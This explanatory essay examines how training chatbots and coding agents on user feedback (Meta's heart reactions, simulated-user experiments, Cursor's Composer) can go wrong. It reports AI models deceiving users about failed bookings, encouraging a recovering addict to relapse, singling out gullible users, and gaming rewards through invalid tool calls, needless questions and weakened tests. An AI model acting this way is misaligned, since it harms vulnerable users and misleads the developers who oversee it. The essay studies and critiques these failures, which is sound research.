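Immediately after reading an answer, people can usually tell whether it addressed their question, whether it was rude and whether they could follow it. They can also say how much effort it took them. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. The votes on BlenderBot 3 also suggest that developers learn more from complaints than from praise.

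A thumbs-up, or a heart reaction like Meta AI's, is weak evidence that advice was good. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to confront a friend, and it assures her that she is right. She presses thumbs-up. A month later the friendship is over, but the log still contains her positive vote. She can't know what would have happened if the chatbot had asked about her friend's side, and the friend never rates the advice.

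Developers can learn a little more by changing the question. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), 159 people ranked advice from different models without knowing which model had written it. One retrained model had a 49.5% chance of ranking above the original when people ranked the advice by immediate preference, and a 56.3% chance when they ranked it by how much they expected it to help in the longer term. They seem to have distinguished what they liked from what they thought would be useful. But they were only predicting what would help, and they also thought the retrained model's advice was slightly more likely to do harm.

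Asking users again a week later would better capture the real outcome, but fewer people would reply, and someone who had read 50 answers that week might not know which had helped. A delay also would not correct a judgement that the chatbot had distorted. If the woman in the example still believes that the quarrel was entirely her friend's fault, she may give the advice the top rating a year later.

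Return visits have the same weakness as thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because coming back shows that ChatGPT is useful. But people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to go back to the sycophantic chatbot. A company that rewarded return visits could therefore teach its model to flatter people even without using thumbs-up ratings.

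For some tasks, a developer can check results without relying on the user's opinion. Bo and colleagues, for example, ran the students' repaired programs on new data. There is no equivalent test for personal advice. Independent raters, like the crowdworkers who judged BlenderBot 3's messages, would be less likely to reward flattery, but they would also hear only one side of the quarrel.

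## Meta AI's heart reactions, and an experiment with simulated users

OpenAI did not report how GPT-4o would have behaved without the thumbs signal. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta ran that kind of comparison on the company's chatbot, Meta AI, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained three versions of a model with different weights on users' approval, then tested all three on real users.

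Han and colleagues measured approval by counting heart reactions. A Meta AI user can press and hold on a message and choose a heart emoji, much as people do when texting a friend. Han and colleagues call this implicit feedback, but it is closer to explicit feedback because users give it on purpose. It is still an odd rating, because someone who sends a heart may only mean "thank you".

### Why Meta wanted users' own reactions

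Hired annotators follow guidelines that researchers write, so a model trained on their choices learns what the researchers think users want. Han and colleagues argue that this is a poor substitute for users' own views once a product has very many users, whose goals and values often differ from the annotators'. Users' reactions come directly from the people the chatbot should satisfy.

The first part of this argument is hard to disagree with, but the second is weaker, because about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages get a heart, and those hearts cluster in a few kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula and gets the right one will probably close the window without reacting. A developer who switches from annotators to hearts therefore gets labels from real users, but mostly when those users feel affectionate.

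Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether new users came back in their second week. When the share of hearts on a person's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher, compared with 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. If half of all users would return anyway, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 52%. But people who already like a chatbot will both send hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that training a chatbot to collect hearts will keep more users.

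### Training on one heart in a thousand messages

Such rare feedback is hard to learn from. A reward model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time but useless for training. A million messages picked at random would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts in their million training examples to 10%, or 100,000. At the normal rate, it takes about 100 million messages to collect that many.

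Each example contained the message, up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and a label of 1 if the user gave it a heart or 0 if not. A correct answer about tax and a rude one both get a 0 if the user doesn't react, so the reward model learns what attracts hearts but very little about what annoys people.

Hearts also come one at a time, on unrelated conversations, whereas a reward model usually learns from two answers to the same prompt. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by randomly discarding one answer from each pair in a public dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs. This is encouraging, but someone had deliberately judged every answer in that dataset, which isn't true of most of Meta's zeros.

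In pairs where only one message had received a heart, the finished reward model scored that message higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to improve only the chatbot's tone or style.

The researchers used the heart-prediction model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is perfect, so Meta could estimate before showing users a new version whether it would get more hearts. But nobody had trained those ten versions to maximise the score, and the forecast can fail for a model trained to do so. Han and colleagues advise using the score only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it mostly measures cheerfulness.

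### What 28% more hearts means

For the main experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each on three tasks at once. The first task used a reward model for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and the second used one for safety, with a weight of 0.3. The third used the heart model, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest score. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

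| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is relative to a very small number. The ordinary version got about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages and the most heart-trained version about 128, a gain of 28 with a margin of error from 19 to 37. The middle version gained about ten hearts, with a margin from less than one to 19. These margins are calculated as if every message were independent, but one user can send dozens of messages and several hearts, so the true margins are probably wider. The smaller gain could well be chance.

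The reward model's forecasts were fairly accurate even here. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two heart-trained versions, somewhat more than the hearts did, but the differences were within the margins of error.

Training changed far more messages than the 28 extra ones that got hearts. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though the length of its answers hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. We can't tell from the test whether people preferred the new tone or found it tiresome in the 99,872 of every 100,000 messages that got no heart.

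Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the middle version and 16% for the last. Those percentages don't mean much, because only the difference between two scores matters in a Bradley-Terry model. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged but shrink the 16% loss to about 2%. Under the model's formula, the middle version's gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the ordinary version's answer about 52% of the time, and the last version's gap of 0.25 means about 56%. That loss is modest, but it applies to helpfulness prompts in general, while the gain is a few dozen hearts.

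The heart model also gave low scores to proper refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Han and colleagues tried using a small safety classifier to remove such examples from the training data, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias. Some of the bias seems to have remained, as both heart-trained versions gave more unsafe answers than the ordinary one. The increase is only about 1.4 percentage points, it didn't grow with the weight on hearts, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. Still, the paper's claim that training raised hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" is generous, particularly for the version with the 28% rise in hearts.

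### Why the chatbot started saying goodbye

People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average message. The goodbye was mostly a sign that a conversation had gone well, but training rewarded the model for saying it. The version trained most heavily on hearts overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes ended conversations for no good reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye in every reply.

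Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in that version, although the middle version already used "bye" nearly three times as often as the ordinary one. When one user greeted it, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Both heart-trained versions also produced about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary one, which could matter more than the farewells. If someone says they are having a bad day, a warm goodbye may earn a heart, but asking what happened might help them more.

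The way the researchers combined the rewards may have made this easier. Each reward model scored answers only to its own set of prompts, so a pointless goodbye on a heart prompt got no penalty from the helpfulness model. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a high heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high. They didn't test this, but it would allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and discourage one when the user has just arrived.

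Another Meta project relied less on hearts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried predicting hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user replied within ten minutes, but used only the thumbs-up and reply predictions, and only to select training examples. Trained annotators supplied the main reward, because users' signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering.

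That choice fits poorly with the argument that users represent themselves best, although the annotators were judging how engaging a reply was, not whether it was accurate. Training on hearts led a chatbot to end conversations, whereas a reward for replies within ten minutes favours keeping them going. Neither signal measures whether the conversation was good for the user.

In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions that Meta released after launch increased people's use of the characters. The exception, version 12, had done best of all on the reward model's scores, beating the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on users' prompts, but in only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the model too far towards the reward model's quirks, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. This is a sensible and easy check for reward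 hacking, but it can't detect harm that users find engaging, because the A/B tests used to confirm an improvement also measured engagement.

### Four ways to please a simulated user

Users can easily notice an unwanted goodbye. A more worrying possibility is that a chatbot might learn to please some users by harming them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this before Meta's paper, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They couldn't ethically test it on real people, so they used language models to play the users.

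| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a problem such as gambling, theft or drug use and wants approval | Encourage the behaviour |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking, for the first time | Play down the dangers so that the user tries it |
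| Political questions | A user's question gives away their political views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and another language model rated the conversations from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. To get finer scores, the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rating model gave each one. A 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6, for example, produced a score of 7.2.

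The top sixteenth of conversations then counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, so a batch of 160 gave ten of each. The researchers trained the chatbot on these with KTO, the method for single upvotes and downvotes, and had the updated chatbot talk to more users. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

Before training, the chatbot behaved well in nearly all cases, apart from some of the action advice and a tendency to agree with people about politics. Within a few rounds of training, harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings. In the booking setting, simulated users gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted an error and high ratings when it falsely said the tickets were booked. They gave these ratings before they could find out that they had no tickets.

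### How a chatbot can single out one user in fifty

In those first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for booking errors, which no user could see, but not for therapy, where many people would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users. Some, whom the researchers call "gameable", gave high ratings to answers that approved of their harmful habits. The others rewarded good advice. The chatbot also saw notes about each user, which described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

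Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. One comparison used a version trained with 10% gameable users. A restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to take a little to get through the week, in two conversations that differed only in how the notes described him. The chatbot told him to take it when the notes described him as overly dependent on its guidance, but advised him against it when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

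A small group can have this much influence because training selects conversations with extreme ratings. Suppose a batch of 160 conversations includes three with gameable users, or about 2%. If all three give top ratings to harmful answers, they supply three of the batch's ten positive examples, or 30%. The chatbot then gets the highest total reward by learning to tell gameable users from the rest, since encouraging everyone's bad habits would lose the approval of the other 98%.

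The chatbot could learn to target gameable users even when the notes didn't call them "gullible". In a follow-up with equal numbers of each kind of user, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group even faster, perhaps because describing someone as gullible normally makes a model more careful. In another version, which is probably closer to real life, nothing in the notes or first messages separated the groups, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and also in 20% of conversations with the others.

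The researchers also asked the therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before it answered. This reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. For the restaurant owner, the chatbot wrote that he needed the drug to keep his job. A developer who searched such reasoning only for openly malicious plans would therefore find very few.

### What safety training and filtering did

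Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, because generic examples of safe answers don't contradict what the chatbot has learned about one particular kind of user.

In their second approach, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the conversations and vetoed the harmful ones before training. They tried four versions, which used a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and the vetoed answers as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and two problems remained.

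In therapy conversations and political questions, the judge recognised most of the harmful answers. But the chatbot could still learn to behave badly from the borderline cases that got through, because users had rewarded those most.

In booking assistance and action advice, the judge missed the subtler answers. To help the judge with bookings, Williams and colleagues showed it the tool's error message and told it that hiding such errors from the user was deception. With the filter in place, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to discourage people from taking the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

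An invented example shows how a filter can do this. Suppose users approve of 100 lies and 100 discouraging remarks, and the judge catches 95 of the lies but only 30 of the remarks. Five lies and 70 discouraging remarks then remain among the approved answers used for training. The filter has removed 125 of the 200 bad answers, but it has made discouragement the most rewarding way to hide an error. A traveller who was lied to about a booking would find out when they tried to use the ticket, but one who was discouraged from taking the trip might never learn that the booking had failed.

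This seriously limits what filters can do, but doesn't make them useless. A better judge than GPT-4o-mini would catch more, and far better models are available in 2026. But the chatbots being trained have also improved, and any filter will favour the approved answers it is worst at recognising.

### Why standard tests missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tested the trained chatbots with two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether the chatbot changes its answer to a quiz question when the user's guess is added. In the other, the user asks for feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics that they claim to like or dislike. The toxicity test checks whether the chatbot writes offensive text when it finishes sentences.

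The scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained with only gameable users. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores, though the therapy chatbot still encouraged harmful habits. A developer who relied on these tests could have concluded that the safety training had worked.

The chatbot passed because none of the test questions came from a gullible person asking for permission to relapse. Testing on real conversations is better, but a small sample can still miss the problem. If the chatbot misbehaves with 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no misbehavior. Williams and colleagues recommend examining suspicious answers from the same kinds of conversations the chatbot trained on. Only the developer can do this, because outsiders don't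 have those conversations.

A developer could also repeat the restaurant-owner comparison on a larger scale, by changing one detail about a user and checking whether the advice changes. This should work well for obvious details such as age, loneliness or past addiction, but it would have missed the colour code, because nobody would have thought to test for it. Meta's safety figures for the heart-trained chatbots are averages over a set of test prompts, so they couldn't show whether a particular group of users got worse advice.

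### Would real users have the same effect?

The obvious objection is that Williams and colleagues built the problem into the experiment by writing instructions that made some users reward harmful advice, which the training then produced. They admit that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always fails, and in action advice the risky choice always turns out well in the short term, which raises the user's later ratings.

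Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. For that purpose, it's enough if a small minority of real users would give ratings like these. Some people do reward validation, and users can't mark down mistakes they can't see. The reply also cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which real people judged the answers and training on human feedback taught models to mislead them about facts and code. The chatbot was small, but Williams and colleagues found similar harm in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

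This reply defends the main claim well. The instructions explain why the chatbot encouraged harmful habits, but not why it learned to do so selectively or why it found a subtler method once the filter blocked the first. The reply is less convincing about speed and scale. The simulated gameable users were consistent, and the researchers got a usable rating from one conversation in eight, compared with one heart per thousand messages at Meta. Real vulnerable people are less predictable, and many would never press a button. A company with millions of users might still collect enough ratings, but the experiment can't show how many it would need.

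In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their simulated users were gameable. They also used a different training method, which compares several answers to the same prompt. This makes a rare harmful answer less likely to enter the training than when the developer picks the extremes from a large batch.

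They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users. In therapy talk, larger models showed much less of this difference. The rank correlation between model size and the difference was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model did better than every smaller one. In action advice and political questions, larger models tended to show more of the difference, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72.

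The two advice settings differ in what the chatbot is told. In therapy talk, it is told that it is a therapist and has notes describing the user as vulnerable. In action advice, it is a general assistant and has to infer from the user's tone that they want approval. When Eshuijs and colleagues changed action advice step by step to resemble therapy talk, larger models no longer tended to do more harm than smaller ones. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning, but they also seem better at noticing when a user wants approval. An ordinary chatbot without notes about its user is more like the action-advice setting, so a developer shouldn't assume that a bigger model will be safer.

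Most of the seven safety benchmarks tested didn't predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy test did, but the link was clear only in action advice. These results come from simulated users, and the largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. The model that played the users also agreed poorly with a second model given the same job, which makes it harder to know how well either would match real people.

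Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to search 1.5 million real conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which risked seriously distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

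Those shares are well below the 2% in Williams and colleagues' experiment, but they count conversations rather than people and leave out moderate cases. More importantly, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. So real users do sometimes approve of the kind of answer that the simulated users were told to reward.

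Some users later regretted what they had done. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages written by Claude to partners, former partners or relatives, and many later said the words hadn't felt like their own. But most users who had acted on a false belief that Claude confirmed still held that belief, so they would probably have given another thumbs-up if asked again later.

Sharma and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on these ratings, so we don't know whether it would have learned to target anyone. They also point out that the high ratings may partly reflect users' considered wish to let someone else decide. But they did use invented prompts to test a reward model that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to mislead the user or take over their decisions.

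## Cursor: retraining a coding agent on its users every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains two of its own models on implicit feedback, such as whether programmers keep or delete the code the AI writes for them. One, Tab, suggests the next edit while someone types. The other, Composer, is an agent that takes a request, reads files, runs commands and changes code across a whole project.

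Cursor began with Tab, which handled more than 400 million requests a day in 2025. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If p is the chance that the user will accept, a suggestion earns on average:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that increase is relative, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but saw fewer bad ones.

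### A new checkpoint every five hours

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, reported that Cursor was training Composer in a similar way ("RL" is reinforcement learning). The cycle runs like this:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from these sessions into reward signals.
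3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs automatic tests on the new checkpoint, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users.

This takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day to users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

Composer still gets most of its training in simulated coding sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sessions that closely copy the product's tools. But Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2 said that a model sometimes detects that its environment is fake and tries tricks to get a better reward.

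Cursor retrains its agent every few hours because the training method requires feedback on the current model. The method's calculations are correct only for on-policy data, meaning actions produced by the model being updated.

Suppose Composer often rewrites a whole file when one line would do, users undo the changes, and after a few updates it rarely does this. If Cursor kept training on the old feedback, it could teach the model to avoid large edits that users need. The old data would also contain nothing about the new checkpoint's mistakes. Jackson and colleagues give a similar reason for using fresh data. The Pong player that Christiano and colleagues trained on judgements collected only at the start failed in a similar way.

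Frequent releases also make slow decline harder to spot. Cursor could release 33 checkpoints in a week at a rate of one every five hours. If each scored 0.2 points lower than the last, a difference too small for most tests to detect, the total loss would be more than six points. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed one from a month earlier would reveal the decline. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether Cursor does this.

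### The A/B results

Jackson and colleagues report these results from A/B testing with Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but the figures are the company's own, and it published no sample sizes or margins of error. It's also unclear whether the percentages are relative or absolute. If users had kept 80% of edits before, an increase of 2.28% could mean 81.8% or 82.3%. With Cursor's traffic, even differences this small may be reliable, but nobody outside the company can check. The shorter wait may explain some of the drop in complaints.

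If the figure for edits measures the share of Composer's edits that users keep, it can also rise when the model avoids hard requests. Suppose Composer makes one edit for each of 100 requests, and users keep 90% of the edits for the 80 easy requests and 40% of those for the 20 hard ones. They keep 80 of 100 edits. If the model then makes no edit for half the hard requests, users keep 76 of 90, or 84%, so the score rises although users get less done. The published results don't include the number of edits each version made, and at one point Composer did learn to avoid risky edits.

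### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer's first reported reward hack involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures then never counted against it.

Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but it can happen without the model intending it. If training makes every scored failure on hard tasks less likely but neither rewards nor penalizes broken calls, broken calls will become relatively more common. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as bad examples.

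The other hack was to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. This was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Composer learned to do it because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write.

Cursor hasn't published the reward formula, but a simple version shows the problem. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0. If p is now the chance that the user keeps the edit, editing earns 2p − 1 on average. Asking therefore earns more whenever p is below 50%, even if the request was clear and the answer won't change anything.

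Now add a cost of 0.5 for a needless question, meaning one that the request had already answered:

| Request | Chance the user keeps the edit | Chance a question is needless | Reward for editing | Reward for asking, no cost | Reward for asking, with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | 90% | 100% | +0.80 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Clear but difficult | 40% | 100% | −0.20 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Ambiguous | 40% | 10% | −0.20 | 0 | −0.05 |

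Without the cost, the model asks about both the difficult request and the ambiguous one. With it, the model asks only about the ambiguous one. In general, asking is better when:

p < (1 − k × n) / 2

Here k is the penalty for a needless question and n is the chance that the question is needless. With k at 0.5, the model asks about a clear request only if p is below 25%. It would still ask about a clear request with a 20% chance of success, so the penalty may need to be higher. Applying a 0.5 penalty to every question would be a mistake, because the model would then guess at ambiguous requests instead of asking.

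Someone still has to decide which questions were needless, and a model might learn to fool that judge too. Training could instead give a question credit for the edit that follows it. If the user's answer raises the chance of a good edit from 40% to 80%, the later edit earns an average reward of 0.60, and asking is worthwhile even with a small penalty for the delay. If the answer changes nothing, asking only adds the penalty. This rewards questions whose answers teach the model something, which were also the ones worth asking in the experiments with the robot Simon.

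In the simple version, the model would still edit whenever p was above 50%. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer's incentive to avoid editing never reversed, because of a quirk in the reward function that they don't explain. They add that editing would have fallen steeply if they had left the function alone. A formula that penalized bad edits but didn't reward good ones would have that effect. Jackson and colleagues caught the problem by monitoring and changed the reward, but did not publish the new one.

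Cursor's tests have to catch both unwanted edits and unnecessary questions. One existing test checks whether Composer leaves code alone when the user only wants an answer. A model that had almost stopped editing would do well on it, so Cursor also needs a test that gives the model clear requests and fails it for asking a question.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder for a model to get away with. They say each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" because people trying to get work done will object, whereas a simulation just gives the cheating model a higher score.

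They add that if the reward accurately captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That's true, but both hacks show that Composer's reward didn't always match what users wanted. The argument therefore depends on whether users notice when the model cheats and react in a way that Cursor records.

Users will notice many of Composer's failures. If it writes code that crashes or deletes the wrong file, the programmer undoes the edit or complains, and the reward falls. Users can also catch mistakes that the designers of a simulation didn't think of, and with a five-hour cycle Cursor can replace a bad checkpoint quickly.

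However, neither published hack clearly supports the claim. Cursor's monitoring caught the clarifying questions, and Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they found the broken tool calls. Cheating can also be noticed in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. It once recovered a missing function's definition from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor found both cases with automated monitoring tools, without involving users.

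The claim fails when users like the bad behaviour, as some ChatGPT users liked the model's flattery in April 2025. A programmer may also be pleased when an agent praises a poor design, and reply happily.

User feedback also fails when users can't see what is wrong with an edit. An agent can make a failing test pass by weakening the test, or get a connection to work by switching off a security check. The program runs, so the user keeps the edit. Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw may not surface for a month. By then Cursor could have released more than 140 newer checkpoints, all trained with edits like that one counted as successes.

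Cursor expects agents to work for longer in the background and users to judge a finished result every few hours. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be rarer but clearer. Users should be better able to judge whether the whole task succeeded, but they will see less of how the agent did it, so hidden shortcuts may become more common. Security scans of the edits that users kept could catch some of these shortcuts.

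### What Cursor tells its users

Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says the company won't train on customers' data if they turn on Privacy Mode. If it is off, Cursor may store prompts, code and editor actions and use them to train its models. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded the same wording on 9 September 2026. Slack's app listing, *Cursor*, describes the purpose more mildly, as improving "product features".

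The Privacy Mode switch is under General in Cursor's settings. Cursor's *Privacy and data* says the mode is on by default for teams and that administrators can stop members from turning it off. People with individual accounts choose when they sign up. In *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, Martisiute (2026) says she allowed training by accident, so the choice can't be entirely clear.

These defaults also affect what Composer learns. If most teams leave Privacy Mode on, Composer's feedback will come largely from people working alone, whose projects may be smaller and less strict about security than a bank's. The bank's programmers may still get the checkpoint trained on that feedback.

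Users have less help finding out which checkpoint they are using. Cursor gives its main releases names, such as Composer 1.5 and Composer 2, but Jackson and colleagues mention no label or notice for the checkpoints released between them. Storing a checkpoint number with each edit would be more practical than sending a notice every five hours, which few users would read. A team that found a flaw could then look for other code from the same checkpoint.

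Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had bought it. Four days later, *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cursor had switched on a new code-hosting service for paying customers without publishing data terms for it. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports an internal inquiry that began after engineers found a possible problem in the weeks before the launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent. An inquiry doesn't prove that any data reached SpaceX. But Cursor notes that Grok Bot has its own data flows, so users can't assume that the editor's Privacy Mode covers it.

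### Training other agents on their users

Other developers have tried parts of this method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's loop for code completion. The system counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so taking 12 seconds to read a long suggestion counts as rejecting it. Cognition, which makes coding agents, was more cautious with its bug-finding agent, SWE-check. It adjusted the training reward based on how people behaved in trials of early versions, such as how long they took to switch away from the agent.

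In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) went further and trained personal agents on users' replies while the agents were in use. They built the system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer. After each answer, a judge model reads the user's next message and marks the answer good, bad or neutral. A repeated request, for instance, counts as dissatisfaction.

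Some replies also explain what to change, such as "you should have checked the file first". The judge turns these into short hints. The system calculates how probable each word of the agent's answer would have been if the agent had seen the hint, then moves the model towards those probabilities. Cursor used a similar technique for Composer 2.5, writing hints for particular mistakes in training sessions.

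Wang and colleagues tested the system only on users played by a language model. A student wanted homework answers without bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows how many sessions it took, on average, before the agent's first reply met the user's wishes three times in a row:

| Method | Three users sharing a model | A separate model for each user |
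|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Training on ratings only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Training on hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Storing notes about the user (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

When each user had a separate model, retraining was no faster than keeping notes. Wang and colleagues point out that notes take up room in every prompt. But a user may be able to read and delete notes, which is much harder with a change to the weights. The shared model learned faster, but its three users wanted different things on different tasks, so their wishes never conflicted. The tests were easy to satisfy with superficial changes. Any grading of at least 100 tokens counted as detailed, and phrases such as "well done!" counted as friendly. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* reports large gains in a personalisation score from the paper's first version, which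 also used simulated users.

The student is another counterexample to the idea that users expose cheating. An agent that hides its part in the homework does what the student wants and misleads the teacher, who gives it no feedback.

Wang and colleagues limit how far a hint can shift the model's word probabilities, and they choose hints that fit what the model was already likely to write. These safeguards mainly keep training stable. The paper leaves two larger problems for later work: users could poison the model with false corrections, and a personalised model might reveal private information. A false correction mostly harms the person who gave it if each user has a separate model, but it could affect everyone who uses the shared model, which learned fastest.
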